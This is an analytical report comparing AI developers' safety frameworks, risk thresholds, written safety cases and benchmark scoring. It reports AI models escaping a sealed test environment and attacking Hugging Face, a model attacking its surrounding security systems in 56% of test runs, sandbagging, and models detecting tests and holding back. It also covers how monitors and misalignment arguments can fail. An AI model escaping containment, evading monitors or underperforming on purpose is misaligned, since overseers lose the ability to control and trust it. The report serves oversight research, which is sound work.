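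On the text alone, the critics have the better case. Under their reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, whereas under its own reading it could wait for evidence that the model had it. OpenAI was more cautious about hacking, where it applied the High safeguards without proof that the model had reached the threshold. In its system card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "proficiency in autonomous operations" and with coherent progress on long tasks. That description falls short of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, but it is a good reason to test for it.

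The dispute mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI told her it was confident it had complied.

### When does a model become Critical?

The wording was tested again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found missing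 in February.

A model meets the Critical definition if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Johnson thought that a plain reading covered the incident, but he conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the flaws the models used may not have been of the most severe kind. The second criterion has no severity condition, so to deny that the models met it, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack was not new or that the targets were not well defended. The company didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level and pointed to a review still under way.

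In August OpenAI faced the same question about Astra, a model not involved in the attack. The company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level but had not yet made a final determination, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

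OpenAI's response was more selective. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Much of the other work on Astra also stopped, but some training and testing continued under OpenAI's strictest security rules. OpenAI could argue that a preliminary finding doesn't trigger the halt, or that the new security rules count as the safeguards it had to specify. The framework doesn't settle either point. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when it published its August account.

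By November OpenAI had added checks at earlier stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

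## Why do recent reports rely more on written judgement?

Developers test for catastrophic abilities indirectly, by measuring skills that those abilities require, such as spotting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model that can't do this probably can't guide a novice through making a biological weapon, so failing the test is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because making a weapon also takes materials, practical skill and secrecy, which the test doesn't measure. Developers therefore use such tests mainly to rule out a danger.

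This reasoning fails if the skill isn't necessary, or if the model could have done better than it did. A model might "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's description of how it looked for this in a model it released in February 2026. Another Claude model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher read the ones it marked as suspicious. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, but conceded that the check could easily miss a subtle form that the model never put into words.

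A more common problem is that models now saturate the tests, meaning they score so close to the top that the scores no longer separate them. If one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 97, the successor may be slightly better or far better. Once a rule-out test is saturated, the developer can build a harder one, treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, or argue from other evidence that it hasn't.

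### Treating a threshold as crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections as a precaution, without proof that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

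The case for precaution is that missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, which is far worse than annoying biologists and security researchers with unnecessary ones. But a company that treats a model as High as a precaution still has to decide whether it is Critical, which requires harder tests. The label also becomes less informative, because "High" may now mean either that the company has proof the model reaches that level or that it can't rule this out.

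OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was unsure whether Astra met the Critical threshold, based on a few days of internal test results and on experts' assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet it, the first of the company's models to do so.

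Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used much less text. During the test, it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

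Experts then tested Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong protections. In the browser, it built an attack that began when someone opened a file, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control.

This is much better evidence than a saturated test, since Astra did a good part of what the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because the first criterion for Critical requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems, using flaws "of all severity levels", and its published examples come from two browser tests and one operating system. OpenAI left out the severity condition when it explained the finding in plain language.

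OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests of ways to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't give a minimum acceptable rate. It relied on other safeguards, including classifiers and monitoring, to deal with requests that Astra didn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. From these and other results, OpenAI concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk.

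### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rebuilt its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around written judgement in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under its earlier scheme of AI Safety Levels, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The main parts of the new policy are recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. The policy also sets rules for what the reports contain, what Anthropic may redact and how outsiders review them.

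The policy still has thresholds. But in its first Risk Report under the policy, Anthropic set out to judge how much catastrophic risk its models posed, given their capabilities and the protections around them.

The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, contains a long argument about misalignment. It deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a model labelled "Model 2". Anthropic separates faults it knows about from faults it may have missed. It also separates "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. The argument rests on eight claims.

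| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities, such as acting without detection | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed | Low |
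| 5 | Protections would work against catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Protections would work against catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's account of the possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Anthropic is least confident in its protections against a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment, so the argument depends heavily on the third claim, that such a model is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the current models' behaviour each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to go wrong and its review of the training it actually used each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

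None of these findings would justify "very unlikely" alone, but together they might if they are independent. Suppose a reader begins by thinking that hidden misalignment is as likely as not, and that each finding is four times as probable for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. Four independent findings would lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.4% (odds of 256 to 1 against). If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, they might be no stronger evidence than one finding, which would leave the chance at 20% (4 to 1 against).

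The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere could affect several findings. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The assessment includes a review by Claude, which is an odd choice of reviewer because Claude's own trustworthiness is in dispute.

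METR supplied an outside review of Anthropic's risk report in October. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from what it had written, but not whether it had described its models and monitoring accurately. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

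The accuracy of the underlying facts had already mattered in biology. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. No test of a model's abilities would have revealed this mistake, because it concerned whether a protection was running. Regular reporting gave Anthropic an occasion to correct itself in public, but readers of the February report could not have spotted the problem.

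### "Low" and "very low"

These arguments now include short grades again. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's system card for the model rated alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". This grade can't be compared directly with the "low" grades in the August Risk Report, because it covers alignment risk as a whole, while each "low" covers one part of the problem, such as harm from faults that Anthropic already knows about. Unless a developer ties the words to numbers, a reader also can't tell whether "very low" means a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

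Anthropic reached its other conclusions about Opus 5 largely by comparing it with earlier models. If it already treated those models as past a threshold, it treated Opus 5 the same way. It also judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos 5, and therefore below any threshold that Mythos 5 had not reached. Zvi found both steps sensible, but he complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". He saw no sign of a remedy.

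The comparison was most disputed in biology. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 in virology, but Anthropic considered it weaker because it wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. Zvi replied that a skilled user could correct much of this with better instructions, and would not let a model sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000 study. His objection concerns elicitation. If better instructions would have fixed the problem, Anthropic treated the model's behavior when left alone as a limit on what it could do.

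Repeated comparison also allows small capability gains to add up. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, a developer could reasonably call each model similar to the one before it. After ten such increases, the newest model would be 63% more capable than the first, and the developer might never have tested it against the threshold.

### OpenAI's safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to give positive reasons for going ahead, whereas a threshold scheme allows the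 developer to go ahead unless evidence shows that the model has crossed a threshold. By 2025, Anthropic had accepted a version of this idea for misalignment. Its policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

OpenAI moved in this direction after its models attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear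 power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that day. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI recommended, for example, that developers penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store records of models' actions where nobody can alter them. A completed safety case would also have to explain why such measures are enough for a particular model. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

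Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim addresses a different way the others could mislead. For instance, if training had encouraged subversion, good test results might show only that the models had learned to hide it.

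### Can a reader check the argument?

The best reason to prefer written judgement is that it can use evidence no single cut-off captures. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its simpler biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, and its harder ones showed a small improvement. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that outside testers disagreed too. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. A cut-off on any one of these results would have given a clear answer, but the answer would have depended on the test. A written assessment can include all the results and try to explain why they differ.

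The same example shows the weakness of written argument. Zvi's best explanation was that the model had detected that it was being tested and held back. Someone else could conclude from the same results that it had barely improved. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and a skilled writer could make either sound convincing. The writer usually works for the company that wants to release the model, and usually knows the results before starting to write. Developers set thresholds in advance to avoid this problem.

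Critics of Anthropic's policy make a similar complaint. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, and its August Risk Report records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may improve a policy, but they make it harder to hold the company to an earlier argument.

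Still, going back to fixed cut-offs would not remove judgement, and a firm limit is of little use when the test is saturated. A better remedy is to write arguments that evidence could clearly refute. For example, one confirmed attempt would refute Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is "sufficient" cannot be refuted so clearly, and would be more useful if Anthropic named in advance the kinds of incident that would show it had overlooked something.

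Developers can also combine argument with numbers. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended measuring how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting limits that would block further progress. A safety case could include such a limit, and exceeding it would invalidate the conclusion regardless of other evidence. If a conclusion about biological weapons depends on classifiers covering all of a model's conversations, the developer can also state that assumption and have someone check it regularly.

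These conditions help outsiders only if someone independent can see the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR had access to sensitive internal data to study how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic then redacted much of the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly address this problem. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

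## Do two developers' risk levels mean the same thing?

Each developer judges its models against thresholds it wrote itself, whether it bases the verdict on a test score or a long argument. OpenAI might report that a model is High in biology, while Anthropic might report that a model has reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. To compare these verdicts, a reader has to compare the definitions behind them.

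### Biological and chemical weapons

The table below uses the definitions that OpenAI published in April 2025, Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic in July 2026. Meta's definitions are as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's entries may change because it plans to rewrite its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. "Off" means the developer judges what the model could do without safeguards.

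| Threshold | Who gets help | Outcome | Compared with | Safeguards | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novice with basic relevant technical training | Creates a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Off | Protection against theft, and against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Highly dangerous novel threat, or production of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help | None stated | Off | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
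| Anthropic: non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Person or group with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Makes or obtains a known weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploys it | None stated | Off (implied) | Level 3 protections or better |
| Anthropic: novel weapons (CB-2) | Team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates | Novel weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 | Best AI models of 2023 | Off (implied) | Level 3 protections or better, across more uses |
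| Google DeepMind: CBRN tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Attack that does significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Off | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before outside release |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | More expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Off | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |
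| Meta: Critical | Varies by scenario, from small low-skilled groups to well-resourced experts | Known, high-impact or novel weapons | What attackers could do without the model | Off (implied) | Halt to development if Meta can't reduce the risk |

xAI is hard to fit into these columns. It covers CBRN weapons under the broader heading of malicious use, and it relies mainly on numerical benchmarks.

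Anthropic and Meta don't say explicitly that they judge models without safeguards, but a threshold for deciding which safeguards a model needs would make little sense otherwise. Microsoft's scheme is less clear, because its lowest grade for CBRN weapons includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about such attacks. Taken literally, this would let Microsoft grade a dangerous model Low if it reliably refuses such questions, while OpenAI would grade the same model High.

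### High and CB-1

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are the closest match in the table. Both concern existing weapons and people with basic technical training, and both lead to measures against theft and misuse. If one model is rated High and another CB-1, a reader can reasonably conclude that the two companies are worried about roughly the same threat.

The definitions differ in ways that could matter for a particular model, though. For High, OpenAI asks whether the model helps a novice create a threat. For CB-1, Anthropic asks whether it helps someone create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. A model that is good at explaining laboratory work but no help with later steps could reach High without reaching CB-1. A model that is poor at laboratory work but good at helping people obtain and use an existing weapon could reach CB-1 without reaching High. If the two levels were points on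 one scale, at most one of these cases would be possible, because any model that passed the higher point would also have passed the lower one.

The two companies also differ on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, while Anthropic names no baseline for CB-1. Imagine that 10% of volunteers complete a planning exercise with 2021 tools, 30% with today's search engines and public chatbots, and 36% with the new model. The model more than triples the success rate compared with 2021 tools, but raises it by only a fifth compared with today's. With the same data, one company could call the help "meaningful" while the other denied that it was "significant".

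With a fixed baseline, a model can't look harmless merely because its predecessors are already public. But the baseline gets harder to use each year, since volunteers in 2026 have had years of practice with AI. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is close to OpenAI's and has the same strength and weakness. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has no fixed baseline, so a model could stop being Critical when a competitor releases something similar.

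### Levels that don't line up

Google DeepMind's level 1 is harder to match with High or CB-1 because Google describes attackers by their resources, not their skill. A microbiologist with a doctorate and a laboratory in her garage has few resources but isn't a novice. A model that could help only people like her might reach Google's level 1 without reaching High or CB-1.

Google also measures the outcome differently, by how much the model adds to expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A model that raises the chance of an attack killing 10,000 people from 1% to 2% adds 100 expected deaths. So does a model that raises the chance of an attack killing a million people from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the smaller attack used a known weapon and the larger one a novel weapon, OpenAI and Anthropic would consider them under different thresholds. Google would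 consider both under level 1, its only critical level for CBRN weapons.

The levels also cover different weapons. Google's CBRN level includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI lists as an area for further research and Anthropic leaves out of its current thresholds. But Google's finding on whether a model reaches that level can be narrower than the level itself. In the summary of Gemini 4 Argon's safety report that Zvi quotes, the finding concerns only "biological information risks".

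OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 both cover novel weapons, but they describe different attackers. OpenAI describes an expert who could develop a new weapon with the model's help. Anthropic describes a well-funded team without such an expert, so its level depends on whether the model could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model could greatly help a top virologist without being able to replace one.

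OpenAI's definition of Critical also includes a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can produce a regulated biological agent without human help. Such an agent may be well known, so this part of the definition has no counterpart in CB-2.

The consequences of reaching these two levels differ even more. OpenAI must halt development at Critical, whereas at CB-2 Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet those recommendations on its own. Readers who treat Critical and CB-2 as equivalent would wrongly expect Anthropic to halt development.

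Two companies may use the same word for different levels of risk. Microsoft's High includes meaningful help for someone with a science or engineering education to make a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's definition. But Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make such a weapon. Under OpenAI's definitions, that model would be only High unless it could also help create novel threats or run the laboratory work itself.

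### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

Some developers have no formal threshold in these two areas. The entries for Meta and xAI come from METR's list of the dangers each framework covered in December 2025.

| Developer | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: does this without human help against many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
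| Anthropic | No threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause |
| Google DeepMind | Level 1: adds expected harm on a severe scale by helping with high-impact attacks | Acceleration level 1: has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation level 1: could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
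| Meta | Covered | Not listed |
| xAI | Covered, as malicious use | Not listed |

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although the earlier version that METR examined listed cyber operations among the areas it covered. Claude Mythos Preview is good at hacking, but the policy has no cyber threshold for it to cross. A comparison that counted crossed thresholds would therefore find none for Anthropic on cyberattacks, whatever its models could do.

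OpenAI also distinguishes High models from Critical ones such as Astra, while Google has a single critical level. Google would therefore report Cyber level 1 both for a model with Astra's abilities and for a much weaker model that had only just reached that level.

A framework can also lack a threshold for a risk because the company covers that risk in another document. Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and now addresses it through other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. However, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published for legal compliance, includes harmful manipulation. A reader who saw only one of these OpenAI documents would misunderstand what the company monitors.

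The thresholds for automated AI research differ widely. OpenAI's High threshold requires a model that works like a good assistant, and neither Anthropic nor Google has a threshold that low. Anthropic's threshold is closer to OpenAI's Critical, but Anthropic requires progress to double in speed, while OpenAI requires it to become five times as fast. Anthropic illustrates its rule with a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's speed-up would give a gain of about 59,000-fold if it lasted a full year. A company whose progress had tripled in speed could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of this part of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

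Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its definition of a threshold for doubling progress because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That threshold would be much easier to reach, since twice as much research work doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

The companies' thresholds also set different cost limits. A model that could replace research staff at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times, but not Google's, which requires roughly equal cost. Each company also measures the model against its own staff. The same model might be able to replace a small team at one company but not a larger or more specialised team at another, so the companies' verdicts wouldn't be fully comparable even if their thresholds were worded identically.

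### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven addressed the security of model weights. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed full elicitation of a model's capabilities.

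xAI and Magic, the two companies that rely most heavily on numerical benchmarks, are not among those seven. That is a worrying combination, because a limit on a test score offers little protection if nobody has to try hard to get a high score.

METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common threats. Nearly every framework covers the first two in some form, but METR's list shows automated AI research in only six. Two companies can also divide the same threat into different risk levels. Magic has a single biological threshold, which a model can reach by helping either a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent or an expert make a novel threat. OpenAI would usually treat the first case as High and might treat the second as Critical.

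The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, reached a similar view. It saw growing agreement on the broad structure of safety frameworks but "significant variation" in how companies put them into practice. It argued that a more uniform approach would clarify what counts as adequate safety and let people compare companies' assurances meaningfully. It planned a series of technical reports to describe current practice and support work on standards, with risk taxonomies (classifications of the dangers a framework covers) and thresholds as one of the subjects. A shared taxonomy would at least make it obvious when a company had left out a danger.

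### Should developers have different thresholds?

Companies have some good reasons to define their own risk levels. They sell different products. Magic builds coding models, for example, and Cohere's framework covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are everyday concerns for its business customers. Companies also offer different kinds of access to their models. A company that lets anyone download its model can't rely on a classifier running on its own servers, and Google considers a small private release less risky than a public one.

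The science of assessing these risks is also unsettled. Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. If every company adopted the same definition of a risk level now and it turned out to be bad, they would all miss the same danger.

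Differences in products and access justify different safeguards, but they are a much weaker reason for different definitions of a capability. Who sells a model doesn't affect whether, without safeguards, it could help a novice make a known weapon. Scientific uncertainty is a better reason for companies to differ, and it supports using a variety of tests and cut-offs. But it doesn't explain why one company describes attackers by skill and another by resources, or why OpenAI chose 2021 as its baseline and Anthropic chose 2023 for novel weapons. Companies could agree on these points and still disagree about how much help is too much.

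A regulator can't rank High, CB-1 and level 1 to decide which of three models to examine first. She would learn more by asking each developer who the model could help, with what kind of weapon, and compared with which tools. The developers could answer without giving up their own thresholds.

She also can't infer a model's protections from its level, because the protections may depend on what competitors do. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's model is similarly capable and less well protected. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, which Fortune (2025) understood to cover even models with "critical risk". Companies also assign the levels largely by their own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed Google's addition of tracked levels but criticised the framework for limited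 external accountability.

The levels are even less useful to a business choosing a model for its staff, because they describe the model without the safeguards that the product will have. A model below every threshold may still invent legal citations, and a High model with strong protections may be a sensible purchase. For most buyers, a level is mainly useful as a warning about restrictions. A biology laboratory, for instance, should expect a model at High or CB-1 to refuse some of its legitimate questions.

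## Can test scores be compared across reports?

Developers often use the same tests, which makes scores look easier to compare than risk levels. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in the spring of 2025. But tests with the same name can differ in their questions, answer format, harness, number of attempts and scoring rule, and the version of the model and its safeguards can also differ. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

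### One virology test, several versions

SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, built the VCT to measure how well a model can help with practical laboratory work. Its paper, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, explains how it built the test. Virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists who were given questions in their own specialities answered 22.1% correctly on average.

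The scoring rule helps explain why experts did so badly. In SecureBio's recommended format, a model earns credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would correctly answer 66% of questions with four statements, but only 35% of questions with ten.

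In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used an easier format of the virology test, in which the model had to pick a single answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, and o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. They suggest that the easier format was saturated and hid a real improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but a reader could not have known how much the choice of format mattered.

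The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the VCT with slightly different questions, and two organisations ran the tests. The change from 59% to 44% does not show that o3's ability declined.

Comparisons with human experts have the same problem. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with expert scores added. But the experts had taken the VCT in a harder format than Gemini had, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note under the chart. The fair comparison is with Gemini's score in the harder format, which SecureBio measured at 37.6%, still well above the virologists' average.

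In July 2026, SecureBio released a new version, VCT-V2, which has 279 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the first model that the company Reflection has made available for anyone to download. Reflection tested Beam on only the 107 questions that don't require an image, and it scored 52%.

| Test | Questions | Answers required | Model scores | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
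| OpenAI's o3 report, April 2025 | Early version | One | o1 59%, o3 59% | 22.1%, from the harder format |
| SecureBio's own tests, 2025 | 322 | All correct ones | o1 35%, o3 44%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% | 22.1% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | 107 of 279 | All correct ones | Beam 52% | 21.1% |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a VCT score of about 54% without its usual harness, close to Beam's 52%. The two models probably answered different questions, because SecureBio tested Sol before its release in June, a month before VCT-V2 came out. The close scores therefore may not mean that Beam, the free model, is almost as good at virology as Sol.

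### Harnesses and repeated attempts

The harness matters most in long tasks, because it affects how much of its earlier work a model can use. ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, measures whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

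The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure when it launched Astra. Many people then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. The comparison suggested that Astra led by 92 points, but about 37 of those points came from the change of harness. Astra still led by a wide margin, 55 points, when both models used the Standard harness.

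Neither score is wrong. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers because it treats them alike, while the Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do with software that suits it. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should use the strongest harness it can, since an attacker might do the same, even though the resulting score may be a poor one for comparing companies.

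Repeated attempts can raise a score just as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that a developer reported hacking challenges as "pass@12" and multiple-choice biology questions as "consensus@32". Under pass@12, a model gets credit for a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 20% chance of success on each would score 20% with one attempt and 93% with 12.

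Under consensus@32, the model answers each question 32 times and the tester grades only its most common answer. Suppose a model picks the right answer half the time on every question and spreads the rest of its answers evenly over three wrong options. It would score 50% if it answered each question once and about 98% under consensus@32.

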